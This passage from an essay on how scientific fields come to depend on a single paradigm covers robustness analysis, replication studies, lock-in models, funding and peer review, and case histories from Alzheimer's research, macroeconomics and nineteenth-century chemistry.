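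Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is a poor substitute for observation. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out the three situations they distinguished. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. If she knows that they are all false, or does not know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Levins proposed his method for models known to be false, so by this argument it fails in the cases it was meant for.

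Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model can be partly true. The models share a set of assumptions, C, but make different simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with each simplification, and the simplifications together cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. If they cover a wide range of possibilities but not all of them, the scientist can still be fairly confident that R comes from C.

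Weisberg illustrates this with models of predators and their prey. In the simplest one, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become more common relative to predators.

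This conclusion still holds when modellers change the assumptions. If the environment can support at most K prey, the ratio becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), which a pesticide also reduces. A pesticide also reduces the ratio if predators stop hunting when they are full. The simplest model also implies that the two populations rise and fall in the same regular cycle for ever, but that result depends on there being no limit at all on the number of prey. The effect of the pesticide comes from assumptions that all three models share.

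Levins and his critics disagree less than they seem to. He accepted that scientists need observations to choose C and to test what follows from it. Agreement shows what C implies, not that C is true. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) argues that agreement can still support the shared mechanism when the simplifications cover the possibilities in the right way. Lehtinen is more cautious, arguing that agreement may confirm a result indirectly without making it highly probable.

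This is a serious limitation for a field with one paradigm. Its researchers may build hundreds of models on the same central assumptions, and comparing those models can show which results depend on the details. In Lakatos's terms, this tests the protective belt. However well the models agree, the comparison cannot show that the central assumptions, which Lakatos called the hard core, are wrong, because every model shares them.

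### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks the debate has focused too much on independence. His example is Robert Brown's work on particles jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that only one kind of pollen moved this way, so he tried others. He then wondered whether some vital force in living matter caused the motion, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and their particles moved too.

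These experiments were far from independent, because Brown used much the same equipment and procedure each time, and a fault in either could have affected every result. The experiments were persuasive because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. On Schupbach's account, a new method is worth adding if it is very likely to give the same result under the favoured hypothesis and very unlikely to do so under some remaining rival.

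Suppose a botanist gives a probability of 0.3 to movements within the water pushing the particles, 0.5 to a vital force and 0.2 to everything else. All of these lead her to expect that another kind of pollen will move, so when it does, she learns nothing. If a vital force were the cause, powdered rock would stay still. If the rock moves, and the remaining explanations all allow for that, the probability of movements in the water doubles to 0.6. But the probability of "everything else" also doubles, to 0.4. This includes the theories nobody has thought of, which worried Stanford.

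Schupbach's account fits the earlier calculation better than his criticism of independence suggests. When two methods share an error, that error is a rival explanation that predicts both results, so the second method can't help rule it out. The advantage of his version is that scientists can use it without estimating how independent their methods are. They can list the ways the first result might be wrong, then choose a method that would give a different answer if the most plausible of these were true.

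Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when the methods are models. One difficulty is that removing one false assumption from a model usually leaves several others, whereas powdered rock really is lifeless.

### A test with drugs and genes

These arguments suggest that findings should hold up better when separate groups reach them in different ways. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this on 51,292 claims, drawn from 3,363 articles, that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. They compared the claims with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured the effects of thousands of compounds on cells, and counted a claim as replicated if the data showed a change in the same direction.

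About 56 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with 50 per cent for random matches. Claims with more support replicated more often. Among claims for which L1000 showed a consistent effect across cell types, doses and durations, those that mostly rested on a single paper replicated 19 per cent more often than chance, and the best-supported ones, with about seven papers each, replicated 45.5 per cent more often than chance.

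To study the effect of research communities, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in L1000. They measured how centralised the work on each claim was with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero if every author wrote the same number of papers about the claim and rises as a few authors account for more of them. They also measured how much the papers overlapped in their authors, methods and references.

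The odds that a claim from the most centralised community would replicate were 0.36 times the odds for one from the least centralised (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 per cent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 52 per cent chance. Independent methods also seemed to matter, as the odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims with the least overlap in methods as for those with the most (3.4 to 11.5).

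These ratios compare the extremes of the sample, so two typical claims would differ much less. They also come from analysing each factor separately. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support largely accounted for the apparent effects of the others. Groups that share authors also tend to share methods, and the data do not show that varied methods help once the teams are independent.

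Cause and effect may also run the other way: outside laboratories may prefer to follow up findings that already look solid, so true claims would attract more independent teams. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between conditions in L1000, but this only partly solves the problem. L1000 is also a single experimental platform with its own errors. Danchev and colleagues reply that it does not have to be perfect, because its results had not been filtered by journals or by a research community's expectations.

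Their figures on agreement are harder to dismiss. Two papers about the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 per cent of the time when they had an author in common, and 88.9 per cent of the time when they did not. Yet claims that the same people kept confirming replicated less often, when they should have replicated more often if the extra agreement had come from better experiments.

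A "community" in this study means the people who published on one claim, which is much smaller than a field. A field can have hundreds of independent laboratories that all rely on the same assumption, and this measure would count them as decentralised. In the simulations in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, scientists could also confirm a result many times without converging on the truth.

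Danchev and colleagues recommend that funders encourage decentralised work and new collaborations, but they acknowledge that people who have worked together before are more productive. Funders would also need to decide whether to pay a second team to use the same method or the same team to use a second method. The example of the fluorescent compounds supports using a second method, since another team with the same method would have seen the same glow.

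## How does a field come to depend on one paradigm?

Researchers may all choose the same approach because it is the best available, or because a few people happened to start with it and their students, equipment and publications made it easier for others to join them than to start elsewhere. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where past investment makes an approach hard to leave even if another would be better.

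### Lock-in by chance

The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The colours could stand for two equally good approaches, and each draw could stand for a student who picks a supervisor at random and learns the supervisor's approach.

If the first three students happen to learn the red approach, four of the five balls are red, and the next student has an 80 per cent chance of learning it too. The share of red balls gradually settles, but it can settle at any value. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely. In the long run, one urn in five ends up with more than 90 per cent of its balls in one colour, although neither colour started with an advantage.

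Early draws matter most because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. The first n draws account for a fraction n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is half after two draws and five-sixths after ten.

Luck matters much less if the urn starts with more balls. The chance that red ends up with over 90 per cent is one in ten when the urn starts with one ball of each colour, but about four in a million when it starts with ten of each. A funder could therefore prevent much accidental concentration by supporting several groups on each approach from the beginning.

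Both colours survive in this basic version, but not if newcomers favour the larger group more than in proportion to its size. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With four red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is then 16/17, or 94 per cent, and eventually every draw is the same colour. This modified version fits research that needs large teams or expensive equipment, where a small group has little to offer a newcomer.

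The analogy with research fails in several ways. Balls never leave the urn, but researchers retire or change their minds, and they can invent new approaches. Most importantly, no colour is better than another, whereas scientists can find out that an approach works badly.

In an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006), popularity and quality both affected which songs succeeded. More than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs on a website and could download them. Participants in eight separate groups saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

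Some evidence suggests a similar mixture in science. *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2015) traced scientific concepts through English texts from 1800 to 2008. Concepts whose early use just passed a threshold could last much longer than those that fell just short, which resembles the stronger version of the urn. But in the paper's model of this effect, widely used concepts that had spread slowly tended to have more innate strength than those that had spread fast.

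### Credit, hiring and peer review

The prize-seeking chemists in Kitcher's model spread out to avoid competitors, but real researchers also need a steady supply of publications to get their next job, and conventional projects provide these more reliably. Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2015) studied millions of biomedical abstracts and compared papers that linked chemicals in new ways with papers that stayed within known territory. The innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but the extra reward did not make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. Foster and his colleagues had to infer that risk because their data did not include projects that were never published.

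Prizes may do little to keep a field from depending on one paradigm. *Science and prizes*, an opinion article about microbiology, argues that prize committees avoid risk by waiting for the wider community to endorse a discovery, and that this discourages scientists from challenging established knowledge.

Hiring can spread one department's approach through a whole field, since students learn their methods from their supervisors. Hunter Wapman and colleagues (2022) found that about a fifth of American universities had trained 80 per cent of the country's American-trained faculty. The study measured where faculty trained, not what they learned, and a prestigious department may contain rival schools of thought. But this concentration means that a change of fashion in a few departments could affect most of the others within a generation.

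Peer review adds another filter, because reviewers have usually succeeded with the existing approach. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested this at an American medical school by randomly assigning proposals for small grants to 142 expert reviewers, who each scored 15. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise, so they were not simply favouring their own specialty. The novel proposals may have partly deserved their low scores, since very unusual projects may be more likely to fail. But if every funder makes the same reasonable judgement, nobody funds those projects.

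### What happens after a leading scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords, and treated each resulting set as a subfield.

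This gave them 3,076 small subfields, averaging 76 papers each at the time of the death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The table shows the changes in yearly publications after a death, relative to the comparison group and excluding the dead scientist's own papers.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5 per cent (imprecise) |
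| By the scientist's former collaborators | −21 per cent |
| By everyone else | +9 per cent |
| By everyone else, among the 1 per cent most cited in biomedicine | +38 per cent |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | −3 per cent (imprecise) |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited such work did not rise.

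The dead scientists had rarely used formal power to keep these people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited a journal. Their fame seems to have mattered more. Papers by non-collaborators increased by 13 per cent after the death of a scientist in the more cited half of the sample, compared with about 4 per cent for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

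The same data give some indication of how concentrated funding affects a field. If one agency provides most of the money, the people it trusts can influence everyone's choice of approach. Among the subfields of the more cited scientists, outsiders' papers increased by 19 per cent where the scientist's collaborators had held a smaller share of the subfield's NIH funding, and by 9 per cent where they had held a larger one. Growth was also weaker where researchers mostly published with one another. These are only correlations, and several of the differences are too imprecise to rule out chance. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* reports that the sudden death of an eminent scientist did not change how collaborators' networks developed, so the surviving groups at least seem to have carried on much as before.

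It is harder to say whether science gained from the newcomers. They published no more in total than before, so they must have done less in other subfields. Their papers were highly cited but did not generally overturn what people in the subfield believed. In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the 2019 version, they drew no policy conclusion and suggested that gatekeeping may help a young field make cumulative progress on shared assumptions.

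The study is also about changes within a paradigm. Azoulay and colleagues chose biomedicine partly because its researchers had agreed since the mid-twentieth century on the basics of how genetic information flows. They note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept a genuine revolution. Their study therefore provides strong evidence about what keeps new people and ideas out of small specialties, but it does not show that a false assumption survives longer for the same reason.

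### Too many papers to read

A larger field should produce more ideas, but its researchers can only use the ones they notice. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when thousands of papers appear every year, readers and reviewers don't have time to understand an unfamiliar one properly, so they look for its connection to work they already know. New ideas also compete for attention, and none keeps it long enough to build a following.

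Chu and Evans's measurements fit this account. They scored how closely the ranking of a subject's fifty most cited papers matched from one year to the next, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. When a subject published ten times as many papers per year, the score was 0.09 higher, about the same increase as when the subject was fifteen years older. In electrical engineering, the largest subject, they also followed individual authors. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 1 per cent of papers, so experienced researchers had changed their habits too.

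Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out the opposite explanation, that a field finds a productive set of ideas and then grows because of it. They adjusted for calendar year, which helps, but a field's success could still affect both its size and its citations.

Citations are also an imperfect sign of what people believe. A columnist in Physics Today noted that researchers can cite a method without sharing any theory, and that the most cited paper in science describes a way of measuring protein. The columnist rejected this explanation, at least for physics, because the most cited papers in one leading applied physics journal are not about methods. A stable list may still be harmless if the papers on it are right. Chu and Evans measured how hard it is for new work to gain attention, and that difficulty would delay a correction if one were necessary.

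### Shared tools

A tool makes some questions easier to answer than others, so researchers who adopt the same tool may gradually come to study the same questions. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem with their benchmarks and hardware.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from older statistical techniques to recent chatbots, and applied it to 41.3 million papers published since 1980. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent, and agreed well with human experts on a sample.

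Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. When each paper was represented as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, the region occupied by a batch of AI papers was 4.63 per cent narrower than that of a batch of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were following the same result without building on each other's work.

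The availability of data explained much more of this concentration than the popularity of a topic or the priorities of funders, which explained almost none of it. A biologist can train a model on thousands of known protein structures, but someone studying the origin of life has few examples to learn from. If researchers who use AI have better careers, ambitious students have a reason to study protein structures instead of the origin of life.

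The narrowing is less certain than the title implies. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, but papers that share any tool might cover less ground than papers in general. To show that AI is unusual, they would need to make the same comparison for other tools, such as electron microscopes. The difference also does not show that science as a whole has narrowed, since AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total and could add to other research without replacing it. They also found some evidence against narrowing, since papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46 per cent more ground than those that cite a conventional one.

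They also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, although the advantage persisted in comparisons of scientists with similar early careers. Most of the evidence predates large language models, so it is only a rough guide to their effects.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry more about methods than topics. In a 2024 article they warned of "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists come to favour the kinds of research that AI tools can do. As Fazelpour and colleagues explain the argument, whoever builds a tool has to decide how to make a question precise, which sources to consult and how to rank the results. Researchers who adopt the tool adopt these decisions too, often without knowing that anyone made them.

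Messeri and Crockett describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers believe they are exploring every possibility when they are exploring only those their tools can handle. For example, a psychologist who replaces human volunteers with a language model can test hundreds of hypotheses in a day, but only hypotheses about behaviour that people have described in writing. Messeri and Crockett's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how common the illusion is. Hao and colleagues' results are consistent with the argument but do not test it, because a field could cover many topics and still study them all in the same way.

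### Have modern institutions made science more conservative?

Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good alternatives to their theories, and he believes the problem has become worse. In *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (2019), he points to three changes. During the nineteenth century, gentlemen who had private incomes, such as Charles Darwin, gave way to professionals who depended on their colleagues' approval. After the Second World War, governments began to fund specific projects that other scientists had approved in advance. Research then moved increasingly into large collaborations, which commit many people to one plan for years.

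Defenders of current theories reply that science has also become much bigger. Ludwig Fahrbach (2011) estimated that about 80 per cent of all scientific work had taken place since 1950, so modern theories have survived far more scrutiny than earlier ones. Far more people might also think of an alternative, and they come from a wider range of backgrounds than Darwin's contemporaries did.

Chu and Evans's results weaken this reply, because they suggest that researchers in larger fields give each new idea less attention. But Stanford's argument also has a weakness. Historians remember the gentlemen who were right, and it is hard to know how many others used their freedom to repeat conventional views or pursue worthless ones. A count of the serious alternatives scientists proposed before and after each change would strengthen his case. The results on peer review and careers show that scientists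 now have reasons to be cautious, but not that they are more cautious than they used to be.

### Lotteries and reserved money

If reviewers tend to reject unfamiliar ideas, a funder could rely on them less. In *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin (2019) added a central funder to a landscape model like Weisberg and Muldoon's. Height represented a project's importance, which could change as research went on. The funder decided which scientists could continue. Under peer review, it chose the projects that looked best given what the community already knew. Under other schemes, it chose some or all projects at random.

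Schemes that included random choice did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape, probably because the community soon learns enough about a small one for reviewers to choose well. Lotteries should therefore be most useful in fields where most possibilities are still unexplored.

How much is lost by awarding grants by lottery depends on how well reviewers can judge applications. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications, and found that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications. However, all 25 had been good enough to win funding, which made them hard to rank. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with better scores later received more citations. Reviewers apparently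 have some ability to predict which projects will do well, and a lottery open to every applicant would waste it.

Most real funding lotteries are partial, with reviewers removing weak proposals before the draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced one in 2013 for unconventional projects. In a survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), 63 per cent accepted the use of a lottery for these grants and 25 per cent opposed it. Only 40 per cent supported it for other kinds of grant. Most applicants also said that the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their applications. The survey measured applicants' views of the lottery. To find out whether a lottery produces more varied or more successful research, funders would have to follow the winners for years and compare them with people chosen in the usual way.

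Funders can also reserve money for unpopular work, as Wu and O'Connor recommend, but they might not spend it. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme officers give small grants to exploratory projects without outside review. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander (2013) judged the programme highly successful at producing important results. Yet the officers spent only about 0.6 per cent of their budgets on these grants, although they were allowed to spend up to 5 per cent.

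Longer grants may have a similar effect, because they allow researchers to fail at first. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private body that supports people for at least five years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists who had shorter NIH grants for specific projects. The Howard Hughes biologists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent by citations and moved into new topics more often. They also had more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones, which is consistent with taking more risks. The institute chose its scientists carefully and gave them generous support, so the length of the grants may not explain the whole difference.

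Some proposed reforms concern attention more than money. In a 2022 presentation, Chu suggested that leading journals set aside pages for work less rooted in a field's established literature, and that universities reward fewer and deeper papers. He also wanted funders to measure how novel a grant proposal is. The measure would have to be hard to manipulate, or applicants could raise their scores by adding an unusual keyword.

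A lottery can only select from the proposals that people submit. Suppose reviewers consider 100 proposals good enough to fund, 95 of them use the dominant approach, and there is money for 20. On average the draw will pick one of the five others, with a 32 per cent chance of picking none. A funder who wants to be sure that somebody is developing an alternative has to reserve a grant for it and, if nobody has applied, look for people who would work on one.

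## What does the history of science show about single-paradigm fields?

Funders who reserve money for alternatives assume that a field without them does worse. Most of the evidence comes from historical cases, usually told by people who already have a lesson in mind. The cases are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: how dominant was the paradigm, what was wrong with it, did a rival exist, and how fast did the field correct itself?

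### Alzheimer's disease

Two proteins build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid-beta forms plaques between nerve cells, and tau forms tangles inside them. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, in which amyloid builds up first and leads to the tangles, the death of nerve cells and finally memory loss. If they were right, a drug that removed amyloid early enough should prevent the rest.

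Genetics provided the best evidence. Some families carry mutations in one of three genes involved in making amyloid, and the carriers usually fall ill in middle age. But these families account for fewer than 5 per cent of cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies* also notes that many older adults have a lot of amyloid and no cognitive problems, while tau and the loss of nerve cells match the symptoms more closely. Amyloid could still start the disease, because something that acts decades before the symptoms need not match their severity.

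According to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*, drugs targeting amyloid dominated late-stage development for years. Between 2002 and 2012, 99.6 per cent of Alzheimer's drugs in development failed. The only success was memantine, which eases symptoms and does not target amyloid. But the failure rate covers drugs of every kind, so it is stronger evidence that the disease is hard to treat than that the amyloid hypothesis is wrong.

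In 2019, the journalist Sharon Begley made the best-known charge of crowding out in the medical news publication STAT. More than two dozen scientists with other ideas told her that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had influenced who got grants, tenure, conference talks and space in leading journals. Their accounts agree with one another, and the studies of peer review and careers give some reason to believe them. But scientists whose proposals deserved rejection might tell the same story. Testing for bias would require comparing the scores reviewers gave to amyloid proposals with those they gave to proposals of similar quality on other causes.

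Defenders of the hypothesis explained the failed trials by saying that the drugs removed too little amyloid, that the patients were already too ill, or that some had no amyloid in their brains. In Lakatos's terms, they were adjusting the protective belt. The adjustments led to a new prediction that clearing much more amyloid from early-stage patients would slow their decline. Trials of two antibodies have since confirmed this.

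Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. They measured decline on the CDR-SB, a scale of thinking and everyday functioning from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with the placebo, a difference of 0.45 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67).

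That is 27 per cent less decline, a difference of 2.5 per cent of the whole scale. If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab were about where the others had been after 13 months, so the drug delayed their decline by about five months.

Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz (2026), in *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, review this trial and one of donanemab in 1,736 people, which reduced the decline on the same scale by 0.70 points over 76 weeks. They warn against ranking the drugs by these figures, because the trials enrolled different patients and used different stopping rules. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6 per cent of people on lecanemab and 24.0 per cent of those on donanemab, compared with about 2 per cent on placebo in each trial, though most people with swelling had no symptoms.

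The donanemab trial also shows a limit of the hypothesis. By the end, 76 per cent of the treated patients had amyloid levels below the threshold for clearance, but on average the group had still declined. Once people have symptoms, removing the plaques slows the disease without stopping it. According to the trade publication PharmaVoice, some researchers now doubt that clearing amyloid can ever do enough, while others think amyloid is the right target but is being treated at the wrong stage of the disease.

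People on both sides often cite the same numbers. HMP Global Learning Network's *Donanemab Shows Clinically Meaningful Benefit for Early Alzheimer Disease* reports that the donanemab researchers called their result clinically meaningful, which they defined as more than 20 per cent slowing. In a joint letter on the Alzheimer's Association website, clinicians and other experts defended lecanemab as a treatment that reduces "the causative pathology". The trial is good evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease, but an average gain of about five months does not show that amyloid is the main cause.

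Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (2026) summarises a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The reviewers described the antibodies' effect on cognition and dementia severity as trivial, and recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

Many researchers objected, and Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) collects their responses. Only two of the 17 trials tested drugs now in use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that averaging failed drugs with successful ones was bound to hide the success. His colleague Robert Howard suggested that averaging hid little, since the benefits in individual trials were generally about 2 per cent of the range of the tests.

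De Strooper's objection is right for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab. The failed drugs still belong in a history of the field because they took up much of its money and time, but they are weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. Jonathan Schott, another critic of the review, pointed out that many of them had little or no effect on amyloid, so their failure does not show what happens when a drug removes it.

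The range of targets has since widened. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) lists 158 drugs being tested in 192 trials at the start of the year. Over ten years, the share aimed at amyloid had fallen from 33 to about 20 per cent, while the shares aimed at tau and inflammation had each risen from 6 to about 20 per cent. UNLV, the lead author's university, gives the amyloid share as 18 per cent, the same as in 2024, so the shift may have levelled off.

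The total number of drugs grew by 35 per cent over the decade, which implies about 117 at the start. The number aimed at amyloid therefore fell from about 39 to about 30, while the number aimed at inflammation rose from about 7 to about 32. Most of the change came from adding other approaches. Even ten years ago, two-thirds of the drugs in trials had a target other than amyloid, although many of these treated only symptoms. A count of drugs also does not measure spending.

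So far the rival theories have a mixed record. *Alzheimer's disease: from molecular pathways to therapies* lists four antibodies against tau that failed in trials between 2021 and 2023. Another theory is that herpes viruses cause Alzheimer's, but in a trial that Davangere Devanand and colleagues reported in 2025, an antiviral drug did not slow the disease.

The most encouraging result for a rival hypothesis came in November 2026. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports interim results for diranersen, which reduces the amount of tau cells make. After 96 weeks, patients on one dose had declined 38 per cent less than those who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. This was a phase 2 trial and the figure is for the best-performing dose, so a larger trial may well find a smaller effect. Even if a larger trial confirms the effect, it would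 not refute the amyloid hypothesis, in which tau is a later step in the same causal chain.

It is therefore still unclear how wrong the amyloid paradigm was. Ulcer researchers eventually found the bacterium they had overlooked, but nobody has yet found a neglected cause of Alzheimer's that explains the disease better than amyloid does.

### Macroeconomics before 2008

By the early 2000s most academic macroeconomists worked with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, and many central banks were adopting them. These models contain households and firms that plan ahead, respond to random shocks and trade in markets where supply has to equal demand. In a simple version for studying monetary policy, one equation describes total spending:

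x = x′ − s(i − π′ − r)

Here x is the gap between output and its normal level, and x′ is the gap that people expect next quarter. The central bank sets the interest rate i. Expected inflation is π′, r is the inflation-adjusted rate that would keep output normal, and s measures how strongly spending responds. When the central bank cuts i, people borrow and spend more.

The equation contains only one interest rate, so every borrower pays what the central bank charges. Nobody defaults and no bank can fail. In the autumn of 2008 the Federal Reserve cut its target interest rate from 2 per cent to almost zero, while the average rate on medium-grade American corporate bonds rose from about 7 per cent in September to over 9 per cent in November. In the model, the cut would have made borrowing cheaper for everyone, but many firms paid more or could not borrow at all. The larger models in use had dozens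 of equations, but the most influential, by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, contained no banks either.

Leading economists were confident in macroeconomics before the 2008 financial crisis. Robert Lucas told the American Economic Association in 2003 that, for practical purposes, economists had solved the problem of preventing depressions. In August 2008, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Olivier Blanchard wrote that "the state of macro is good".

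Others had warned of trouble. Hyman Minsky had argued since the 1960s that long periods of stability encourage people to borrow until the financial system becomes fragile. Claudio Borio and William White, at the Bank for International Settlements, warned in 2003 that low inflation could hide dangerous credit growth. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that bankers had incentives to take risks of rare but very large losses, and that lending between banks could freeze. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Rajan's basic premise largely misguided.

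After the 2008 financial crash, David Colander and colleagues (2009) accused academic economists of a systemic failure because they built models that left out the causes of crises. Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize for his theory of growth, told a congressional committee in 2010 that the standard models treated the whole economy as if it were one consistent person making plans.

The defenders had several answers. Lucas argued in 2009 that nobody should expect economists to predict a crash, since investors who could see one coming would sell at once and cause it earlier. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt (2018) wrote that earlier modellers had left out financial trouble because it had seemed to play little part in postwar recessions in America and western Europe. They added that regulators and bankers had also failed to notice how vulnerable lenders outside the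 ordinary banking system had become.

Some economists had already put financial trouble into DSGE models. In 1999 Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published a version in which firms pay more to borrow when their assets lose value, which makes a recession worse. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide (2015) later tested a model of this kind. Given only data up to the third quarter of 2008 and the size of the next quarter's jump in corporate borrowing costs, it correctly predicted a sharp recession with only a modest fall in inflation.

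This test seriously challenges the claim that the whole framework was useless. The model still needed the start of the panic as an input, and a central bank would have wanted to know earlier. But economists already had the component the model lacked, and by 2011 Gertler and Peter Karadi had published a model with banks that could run short of capital. The field repaired its models within about three years, which is fast, but only after the crisis had put millions of people out of work.

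It is unclear whether adding banks was enough. V. V. Chari, who testified alongside Solow, said that anyone with a coherent story about the economy could tell it in a DSGE model. A framework that flexible is hard to refute, because economists can add whatever caused the last crisis and still fail to predict the next one. Feyerabend complained that theories without rivals are hard to refute too.

The case also raises a problem for the view that rivals protect a field. The field had critics in Rajan, Borio and White, who held senior posts and spoke directly to central bankers, but it did not act on what they said. Longino's requirement that a community respond to criticism fits this failure better than Feyerabend's demand for more theories.

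Dirk Bezemer (2009) looked for people who had publicly predicted the 2008 financial crisis and explained how it would happen, and found twelve. This shows that foresight was possible, but we can't tell from it whether their methods were reliable, because he did not count the people who reasoned in similar ways and predicted crises that never came.

### Rival systems in nineteenth-century chemistry

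Chang's main evidence for pluralism comes from chemists who kept several incompatible systems going for decades. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), he uses this history to illustrate his claim that science benefits both from tolerating several systems and from letting them interact.

Methods of determining atomic weights provide examples of both. In 1808 John Dalton assumed that water was HO because that was the simplest possibility. Chemists who relied only on weights could analyse compounds accurately but could not determine water's formula. Others measured gases and found that two litres of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two litres of steam. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro suggested that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Each oxygen molecule would then have to supply two molecules of steam, so it must split into parts containing at least one atom each. If hydrogen molecules are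 also pairs of atoms, water is H₂O.

Organic chemists studied water's formula by replacing its hydrogen. Potassium drives out only half of the hydrogen when it reacts with water to form potassium hydroxide, and chemists could replace the other half separately. Since chemical reactions cannot split a hydrogen atom, a water molecule must contain at least two. Around 1850 Alexander Williamson showed that alcohol and ether fit the same pattern, because a group of carbon and hydrogen atoms takes the place of one of water's hydrogen atoms in alcohol, and two such groups take the place of both in ether.

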